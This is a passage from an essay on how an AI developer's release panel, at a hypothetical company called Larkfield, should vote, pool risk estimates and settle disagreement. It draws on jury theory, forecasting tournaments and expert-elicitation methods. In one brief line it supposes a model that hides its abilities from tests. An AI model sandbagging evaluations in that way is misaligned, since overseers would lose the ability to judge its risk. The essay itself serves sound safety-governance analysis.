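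In this example, a 5–0 vote for release is weaker evidence of safety than a 4–1 vote. A safe model is about 13 times as likely as a dangerous one to get exactly four votes, but only about three times as likely to get all five, because a single dissent shows that the reviewers weren't all following the report. *When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges may be under someone's control. An honest court and a controlled one are hardest to tell apart when the vote is unanimous, so the best rule may acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, had such a rule. Larkfield shouldn't copy it, because a company could easily arrange for one reviewer to cast a token vote against release. But after a 5–0 vote, the chair should ask what each reviewer knew that the others didn't.

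Anthropic's February Risk Report left out the unfiltered contractor platforms, so five careful readers could all have missed them. A stricter voting rule wouldn't have helped. Larkfield would do better to give its reviewers different evidence. For example, one could read the raw test logs, another could interview the engineers, and a third could commission a separate attack on the filter. If that reduced the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, the five would be as informative as 2.8 independent reviewers, which is more than Larkfield could get by adding any number of people who read the same report.

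Some dependence will remain whatever the company does. In a handbook chapter with the same title as their encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, if the evidence is held fixed, reviewers who read the same file may err independently of one another, but if the file is misleading, each is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the claim that huge groups are infallible, but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

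### Voting against one's own evidence

Unanimity may have another weakness, even when each reviewer has independent evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that it can give jurors a reason to vote against their own evidence. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, so a juror who thinks this through will vote as though they had. If the others are voting on their own evidence, that evidence must point strongly to guilt, perhaps strongly enough to outweigh her own evidence of innocence, and so she votes guilty. When several jurors reason like this, a unanimous verdict rests on much less evidence than it seems to, and the rule may lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals.

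A release panel that requires unanimous approval is in the same position. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that Larkfield accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent. A reviewer whose evidence suggests danger knows that her vote matters only if the other four vote yes. If they are voting on their evidence, the chance of danger in that case is only 0.9 per cent, even counting her own evidence, so she votes yes too. But if everyone always did this, the yes votes would contain no information. The theory therefore predicts a balance in which no reviewer can do better by changing her strategy. In this example, reviewers whose evidence suggests danger vote yes about a third of the time, and a dangerous model has a 4.5 per cent chance of passing, compared with 0.2 per cent if everyone voted on their evidence.

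The problem almost disappears under Larkfield's actual limit of 1 per cent. Four approvals then barely outweigh one adverse finding, so reviewers have little reason to ignore their own evidence. A dangerous model passes about 0.3 per cent of the time. Strategic voting is mainly a danger when the rule is much stricter than the members think it should be.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people, each with private information about which of two states was true, decided by majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information indicated innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but the groups' decisions less well, because one person who sticks to her own evidence can prevent a unanimous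 conviction.

### What if members can talk first?

Members of a release panel can ask one another about their evidence, whereas the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model have to guess at it from the voting rule. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members wanted the same thing and in groups whose members' interests conflicted. The rules produced significantly different results when members could not talk to one another, much as theory predicts. Discussion significantly reduced those differences and led to better decisions under every rule.

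*Deliberative Voting* offers a theoretical explanation, at least for rules short of unanimity. After talking, members can agree on a decision and all vote for it. If the rule requires three or four votes out of five, no single member can then change the result by switching, so majority and supermajority rules allow the same outcomes. Under a unanimity rule, one member who switches can still block approval.

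Strategic voting is therefore a weak objection to unanimity on a panel that talks openly. But if a reviewer at Larkfield hides her doubts because she is afraid of the chair, her colleagues again have to guess what she knows, and the choice of rule matters more.

Feddersen, quoted in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), says that requiring unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". But a strict rule can make a panel look for more evidence. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that chooses at each date between voting for one of two options and gathering more information, and stops when enough members vote for the same option. In this model, stricter rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and simple majority is more vulnerable to impatient members. At Larkfield, three reviewers who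 want to launch on Monday could end the discussion under simple majority. If approval needed four votes, the other two could insist on another test. That is a good reason to prefer a supermajority when a launch date is putting pressure on the panel, though the two could also delay a sound decision.

### Voting on the claims or on the release

A panel can also contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Suppose three reviewers judge Larkfield's safety case, which requires both that the safeguards hold and that monitoring catches failures.

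| | The safeguards hold | Monitoring catches failures | Release Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts each claim by two votes to one but rejects the release by two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Larkfield releases Heron if the panel votes on the claims and lets those results decide, but keeps it inside the company if the panel votes directly on the release. A chair who knows her colleagues' views could therefore get the result she wants by choosing which question to put to them.

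The contradiction can be much larger when a safety case has more parts. Suppose five reviewers judge a case with eight claims, like Anthropic's on misalignment. They all think the conclusion needs all eight claims, but each reviewer rejects a different one. Every claim would pass with at least four votes, yet all five reviewers would reject the conclusion.

Voting on the claims tends to be more permissive than voting directly on release. If each of the three reviewers is right about each claim 70 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent, claim-by-claim voting releases Heron 61 per cent of the time when both claims are true, compared with just under half the time for a direct vote. When one claim is false, the release rates are 17 and 11 per cent respectively.

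A direct vote is therefore safer here, but the engineers couldn't tell from the 2–1 defeat alone that reviewer B wants better monitoring and reviewer C wants a stronger filter. The panel could vote on both the claims and the release, and require a majority on each. Heron would then stay inside the company, and the engineers would know what each objector wanted them to fix. The extra votes take very little work, and when the results conflict, the panel has to discuss the conflict before anyone reports a recommendation.

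### The case against voting

Even a well-designed vote doesn't record how confident people are. The five reviewers would vote 3–2 to release the repaired Heron, with the two objectors putting the risk at 3 and 6 per cent. The vote would also be 3–2 if both objectors had put the risk at 1.1 per cent, or both at 40 per cent, though the chief executive ought to treat these cases very differently. Averaging the probabilities would keep some of this information, but it has its own problems.

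A vote can also hide a disagreement about values. Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct and that members are trying to find it. When reviewers agree about the risk but weigh the harm of delay differently, counting their votes can't show which of them is right about Heron.

The more practical worry is that voting spreads responsibility. If five independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, one member's vote decides a simple majority only when the other four split evenly, which happens about 26 per cent of the time. A busy reviewer might reasonably conclude that spending an extra evening on the file is unlikely to change the result. The chief executive can also blame the panel if Heron later causes harm.

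These are good reasons not to let a vote count alone make the decision, but they don't justify having no vote. If an advisory panel only discusses the evidence, the chief executive can describe almost anything it said as broadly supportive, and the board may have no way to tell that she went against the advice. A recorded vote of 4–1 against release makes the override visible, as the written no-go votes did when Michael Griffin approved Discovery's launch. It also makes her responsible for the decision, because she can't claim to have followed the panel.

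The record does this only if it reaches someone with authority over the chief executive and the panel votes before she announces what she wants. Each reviewer could write down a vote, a probability of serious harm and any claim in the safety case that he or she rejects. This would take a few minutes and answer most of the complaint about lost information. If the chief executive released Heron after a 4–1 vote against it, the directors would know how likely the four objectors thought serious harm was and which claims they rejected.

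## What do forecasting tournaments show about combining judgements?

After five reviewers have each estimated the probability of serious harm, somebody has to combine their estimates. Much of the evidence on how to do this comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people assign probabilities to the same future events and the organisers later score them against what happened. Groups have done much better in tournaments than their typical members, partly because of how organisers trained and selected forecasters and partly because of how they combined the answers. But most tournament questions concern fairly ordinary events, such as elections, while a release panel has to judge rare disasters.

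### How a tournament keeps score

Tournament organisers write questions that will have a definite answer by a set date. One question from 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters state a probability and can usually revise it until the question closes.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome. The result counts as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. For example, a reviewer at Larkfield might put an 80 per cent chance on somebody publishing a way round Heron's filter within three months. Her score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if somebody does, and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if nobody does. A forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.5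 either way.

Under this rule, the reviewer gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 80 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.32. If she claims to be certain, it is 0.40, which is worse, so she gains nothing by exaggerating to get her colleagues' attention.

To score well, a forecaster needs both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. A forecaster who gave every model the same long-run average risk could be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose which models to release.

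### What made forecasters better

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their answers into its official forecasts (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit its lead over a simple average of the crowd's forecasts to training, to teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, to groups of the best forecasters, and to better formulas for combining forecasts.

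Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, measured the effects of training, teamwork and selection over the tournament's first two years, on 199 questions. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training, so differences between those groups are good evidence of what training and teamwork caused. These are the average Brier scores of individual forecasters in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

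| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average the estimates they could find, and to watch for overconfidence. In the middle two weeks, it improved the scores of people working alone by about 8 per cent. Working in a team improved scores by about 18 per cent. Members of the more accurate teams shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's.

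In the first year, Mellers and colleagues also had some people work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts. These forecasters did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than people in teams. The scores measure each person's accuracy rather than the accuracy of a group's average, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for keeping judgements private. Someone who moves towards the crowd usually becomes more accurate but adds less new information to the average. The results strongly support letting reviewers discuss evidence, but only weakly support letting them see one another's numbers before giving their own.

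The superforecasters were the top 2 per cent from the first year, 60 people whom the project split into five teams of twelve. They improved in the second year, when they should have slipped back towards the average if luck had explained their first-year results. In the middle two weeks, they scored about a third better than the trained ordinary teams. But they also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams, so the gap reflects ability, effort and working with other good forecasters. A developer that picked reviewers for their past accuracy but gave them only an afternoon per model shouldn't expect the same gain.

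The project's best formula for combining forecasts gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 per cent. Mellers and colleagues report that such formulas reduced errors further but give no separate figure for this reduction.

Even good methods can fail on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked forecasters whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the usual rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. An organiser can therefore learn very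 little about who forecasts well from one surprise, and a release panel may never have more than one to learn from.

### Pooling five estimates

Suppose Larkfield's panel is reviewing Heron's successor. The five reviewers put the chance that release would cause a catastrophe at 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 10 per cent. Larkfield still judges a catastrophe to be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe model, so its limit is 1 per cent. Four of the five reviewers would therefore release the model.

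The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. Averaging the log-odds means converting each probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9 and 0.5 per cent becomes 1 to 199, then averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to odds, here about 1 to 117. Extremising multiplies the log-odds of the pooled figure by a number greater than one (1.5 in the table), which moves the figure further from 50 per cent.

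| Rule | Pooled probability | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4% | No |
| Median | 0.5% | Yes |
| Average of log-odds | 0.85% | Yes |
| Average of log-odds, extremised | 0.08% | Yes |
| Mean, extremised | 0.38% | Yes |

Whoever chooses the rule can therefore decide the outcome, so they should have to choose the rule before seeing the estimates. The rules differ most in how much power they give one worried reviewer. If the other four estimates stayed the same, any estimate from her above 3 per cent would raise the mean above Larkfield's limit, which comes close to giving her a veto. If Larkfield averaged the log-odds, her estimate would have to be above about 20 per cent to have the same effect. If it used the median, it would release the model even if her estimate were 100 per cent.

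The mean is the correct rule if exactly one reviewer understands how the model will behave and Larkfield has no idea which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10 per cent, and that alone adds 2 percentage points to the combined estimate. The median makes sense when extreme answers are mostly mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, and nobody can check them. It is a poor choice when one side of the disagreement matters far more than the other, because the result is the same whether the most worried reviewer answers 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

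Averaging log-odds suits people whose estimates differ by factors of ten, as they often do for small risks. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, each reviewer should multiply her odds by ten, and the pooled odds then rise tenfold too, which isn't true of the mean. But one reviewer who is extremely confident that nothing will go wrong can sharply lower the pooled figure. If the least worried reviewer had written 0.001 per cent instead of 0.2, the pooled figure would have dropped from 0.85 to about 0.3 per cent, while the mean would hardly have moved. A single answer of zero would make the pooled figure zero, whatever the others wrote.

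Extremising is justified when people have different evidence that points the same way. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and five people each find a separate clue that on its own raises the odds to 4 to 1. Each person forecasts 80 per cent, so the average is also 80 per cent. But the five clues together give odds of 1,024 to 1, a probability above 99.9 per cent. If all five had found the same clue, 80 per cent would be right. IARPA's volunteers read different newspapers and knew different countries, whereas release reviewers mostly read the same file, and their errors are correlated.

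For rare events, extremising can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one in 1,000 models like the one under review causes a catastrophe, and two reviewers each find a different fault that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. Each reviewer will put the risk at about 0.5 per cent. Together the faults multiply the odds by 25, so the correct estimate is about 2.4 per cent. Extremising away from 50 per cent would push the combined estimate below 0.5 per cent, even though both reviewers found reasons to worry. The estimate should instead be moved away from the usual rate of such events, but nobody knows that rate for catastrophes caused by AI models.

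A release panel should probably not extremise at all. If it has to produce one number and can't investigate further, the mean is the safest of these rules, because a mistaken release is much worse than a mistaken delay.

Usually, though, Larkfield can investigate further, starting with the reviewer who wrote 10 per cent. Perhaps she noticed that the filter isn't running on one group of servers. An engineer can check that in an afternoon, and if she is right, the other four estimates came from people who didn't know. Perhaps she counted any large theft of data as a catastrophe. Then she has answered a different question and should answer again. Or perhaps she has no specific fault in mind but thinks the tests can't rule out a model that hides its abilities. Then the panel has a real disagreement that another hour with the file won't settle. Larkfield should respond differently in each case,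 even though the five numbers are the same. An employee who had known about Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms in February might well have been the outlier on a panel like this one, and taking the median would have discarded her answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on catastrophic risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives designed to reward persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Both groups were credible, but they still disagreed after months of contact. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended by putting the chance of a global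 catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent.

Nobody can score those answers before 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered progress on three standard tests and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached Olympiad gold in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. A forecast of 2.3 per cent scores 1.91 if the event happens, and the worst possible score is 2.

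Participants overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved on the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain for little effort. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts didn't beat the trend formula either. A release panel could apply this finding by plotting the scores of the last few models, extending the line, and asking any reviewer who expects the next model to fall below it to explain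 why.

### The LEAP panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys planned to last three years. Its members are AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100.

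The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If a developer asks its reviewers for the probability of "serious harm" without defining it, some might estimate the chance of the smaller disaster and others the larger one, and the average would combine estimates of different events.

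LEAP's wording has caused trouble too. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the report and post that launched the panel, after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed one result. The question had asked members to predict what the panel would later conclude, rather than what would happen.

So far, the panel has also tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model in 2026 to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test, and didn't expect 33 per cent until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three. Opinions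 also varied widely, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record at the time was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey closed.

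The same panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a demanding definition that includes outperforming nearly all professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Given the panel's record on shorter-term questions, those dates could well be too late.

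### Biological risk and the value of safeguards

Forecasters can also estimate how effective a safeguard would be, which is close to what a release panel has to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

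The survey also included a scenario in which AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models' safeguards against circumvention and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer controls only the first measure, so it can't claim the whole reduction in its safeguards report.

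Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested it, so the five-fold increase in risk that participants forecast applied to technology that already existed. Such errors about timing matter a great deal to anyone deciding when to prepare. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, relies on forecasts to bring a model under review during development. The errors matter less to a panel reviewing a finished model, because the panel can test what the model does and needs only a forecast of how that would affect risk.

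Forecasts have also been too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compares predictions with the result of a mid-2025 randomised trial of whether language models improved people's performance in the laboratory. The median forecast was 27 per cent and the result was 5 per cent. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After participants had seen the result and one another's forecasts, most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, and the estimates drew noticeably closer together. This suggests that a relevant experiment can reduce disagreement that argument alone often can't.

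Together these results suggest that people underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and may overestimate how quickly a good test score turns into practical ability. The evidence for the second claim is a single trial with models that are now old. The first claim has more support, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's tests were mostly close, though about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a commentary on the field, reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. It also includes a reply from some experts that AI abilities rise together, so a dozen missed forecasts may amount to one mistake. That is a fair point, but a panel that has been surprised in the same direction for four years should still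 widen its estimates.

### What tournaments can't do for a release panel

Tournaments improve judgement mainly through feedback, and people forecasting rare harms get almost none. Suppose one reviewer always puts the risk of catastrophe from a release at 0.5 per cent and another always puts it at 2 per cent. If Larkfield released 50 models without a catastrophe, that record would be only about twice as likely under the first reviewer's estimate as under the second's. At six models a year, Larkfield would need more than eight years to release that many.

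The Brier score is also too insensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If nothing goes wrong, the scores for forecasts of 0.1 and 1 per cent differ by 0.0002 points, although one reviewer thinks the danger is ten times as great. A logarithmic score, which Mellers and colleagues also used, penalises extreme overconfidence more heavily when the unlikely event happens. It would suit a release panel better, but it still can't distinguish good reviewers from lucky ones until something has gone wrong.

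Release forecasts are also hard to check because the decision changes the outcome. If the panel estimates a 10 per cent risk and Larkfield withholds the model, nobody will find out whether 10 per cent was right. Larkfield can instead ask for the chance of a serious incident if it releases the model and the chance if it waits, but it can score only the forecast for the choice it makes. The two forecasts may also mislead Larkfield about the effect of waiting. It tends to delay a model when something has already gone wrong, so incidents may be more common in the months after a delay. A forecaster who correctly predicts this hasn't shown that delays cause incidents. Astral Codex Ten describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute study the problem with a computer strategy game, which, unlike a real release, they can replay from the same point with a single change.

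AI systems may soon make ordinary forecasts cheap enough for developers to request hundreds per model. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, and an analysis that July found them level with superforecasters on one evolving set of questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions that begin with "if", the kind a release panel would ask. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, adds that there is no settled way to check AI-simulated experts against real outcomes, and that human experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard either. A developer that used its own model to forecast the danger from that model's successor would also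 have a conflict of interest.

Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the Forecasting Research Institute couldn't use the scores to judge whether the more worried or less worried participants were more credible. The institute had cautioned in an earlier post that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI, distant events or situations unlike the past. With only 38 questions, each person's score is a rough measure of skill, so the tournament may have missed a real link.

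Larkfield can at least ask its reviewers questions whose answers it will soon know. Before each test, they could forecast how many of the fifty flaws the model will exploit and whether hired attackers will beat the filter within three days. Ten such questions for each of six models a year would give every reviewer 60 scored answers. If a reviewer's 90 per cent forecasts come true only 60 per cent of the time, the chief executive has good reason to discount her certainty about catastrophe too. An excellent record would show that a reviewer understands the tests, but her 0.2 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

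## What can a panel do when discussion leaves its members divided?

Reviewers who still disagree after a long discussion have alternatives to a majority vote. They can estimate again under a procedure that limits how they influence each other, give more weight to whoever has judged similar questions well, or agree on an experiment that would change somebody's mind. Which of these will help depends on why they disagree and how the discussion has already affected their estimates.

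### What discussion does to estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate guesses about facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, but they sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk to one another. They answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average answer, all 12 answers or nothing, depending on the question.

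Seeing other people's answers brought the students' estimates much closer together without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined estimate. The true figure was more often near the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. Their agreement could therefore have misled an official who had asked them for advice.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues report a much more encouraging result from 5,180 people at a public event. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and finally everyone answered all eight again alone. The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the questions that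 nobody discussed, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3 per cent, so repetition alone can't explain the gain.

The most important difference is that the students in Zurich saw only numbers, while the people at the event could exchange reasons. A student who saw a guess of 5,000 murders couldn't ask where it came from. When Navajas and colleagues asked how groups had reached agreement in a follow-up experiment with 100 people, sharing arguments got the highest rating.

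The other difference is that Navajas and colleagues averaged across separate groups. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but pushed the groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could partly cancel out. One group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the benefit appeared only with three or more groups. A developer with a single release panel shouldn't expect the same gain.

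Seeing other people's numbers can sometimes help. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by a similar amount whether people saw all the other answers or only their average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and on whether a few people have most of the influence. This may explain much of the conflict between the earlier results. It also means a panel can't tell whether discussion has helped unless it recorded its members' first estimates.

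### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires. A coordinator sends the same questions to all the experts, who each answer privately and give reasons. The coordinator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. After a set number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the coordinator reports the median estimate and the spread. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for the experts, lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the method's core principles.

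In an early study that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and five rounds of questions brought them much closer together. Nobody knows the right number, so their convergence is not evidence of accuracy.

Better evidence comes from questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi generally did better than combining the estimates of people who didn't interact, with 12 studies in its favour, two against and two ties. It also generally did better than ordinary discussion groups, with five studies in its favour, one against and two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures.

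The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, suits large groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it with 272 experts in 37 countries, who estimated how severe the harm from 24 types of AI risk might be over five years. The main objection is that experts may move towards the middle because repeatedly defending an unusual answer is tiring. Anonymity protects a junior reviewer from pressure by a powerful chair, but it also stops colleagues from questioning her about facts that only she knows.

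The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds a discussion. Experts study the background material and privately make a first estimate with written reasons. A facilitator collects the estimates and leads a discussion about where they differ. The experts then make a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree or change their minds. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.

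In IDEA, experts give four numbers for each question, which are the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. A reviewer might put the chance of a serious incident between 0.2 and 5 per cent, with a best guess of 1 per cent and 70 per cent confidence in the range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk and that a single probability can hide that ignorance. For example, two reviewers may both write 1 per cent when one has good evidence and the other has almost none. Collecting a range and a confidence level partly addresses this objection.

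Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved both. These results support the procedure well, at least for questions whose answers become known within months.

### Weighting experts by test questions

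Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a "classical model" that instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the organiser does or soon will.

For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest values, and one above her highest. The calibration score measures how plausible her actual pattern would be if she were perfectly calibrated. An information score rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range will almost always contain the true answer. Her weight is the product of the two scores,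 or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

Overconfidence sharply reduces an expert's influence. An expert gets a calibration score of 1 if the correct answers to 20 questions fall in exactly the expected pattern. If five fall below her range, five above it and five in each half of it, her score is about 0.0001 and she has practically no influence on the result.

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017. When they scored the method on the same questions that had set the weights, it outperformed equal weighting in 32 of them. This test favours the method because the weights already fit those questions, as Robert Clemen had pointed out in 2008. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and scored the method on the rest. It still outperformed equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information.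 But its advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on calibration alone. This is a serious reservation for a release panel, which has more to fear from false confidence than from vagueness.

With only five reviewers, the formula might also give nearly all the weight to one of them. And it can only be as good as its test questions. For AI risk, these should cover each step from the model to the harm, because a reviewer who understands software tests may know little about criminals. Larkfield could ask reviewers to forecast its own test results and the share of companies that will install a published security fix within thirty days. It could also ask them to estimate what the typical ransomware victim paid last quarter, just before the figures are published. The laboratory trial in which forecasters expected an effect five times too large would have made a good test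 question on biological risk.

Cooke's formula weights experts' judgements by their performance on test questions with known answers. Like the short-term questions in the Persuasion Tournament, these may not show whose view of catastrophe to trust, so the formula is most useful for estimating the intermediate steps that could lead to one.

### Estimating what AI adds to a cyberattack

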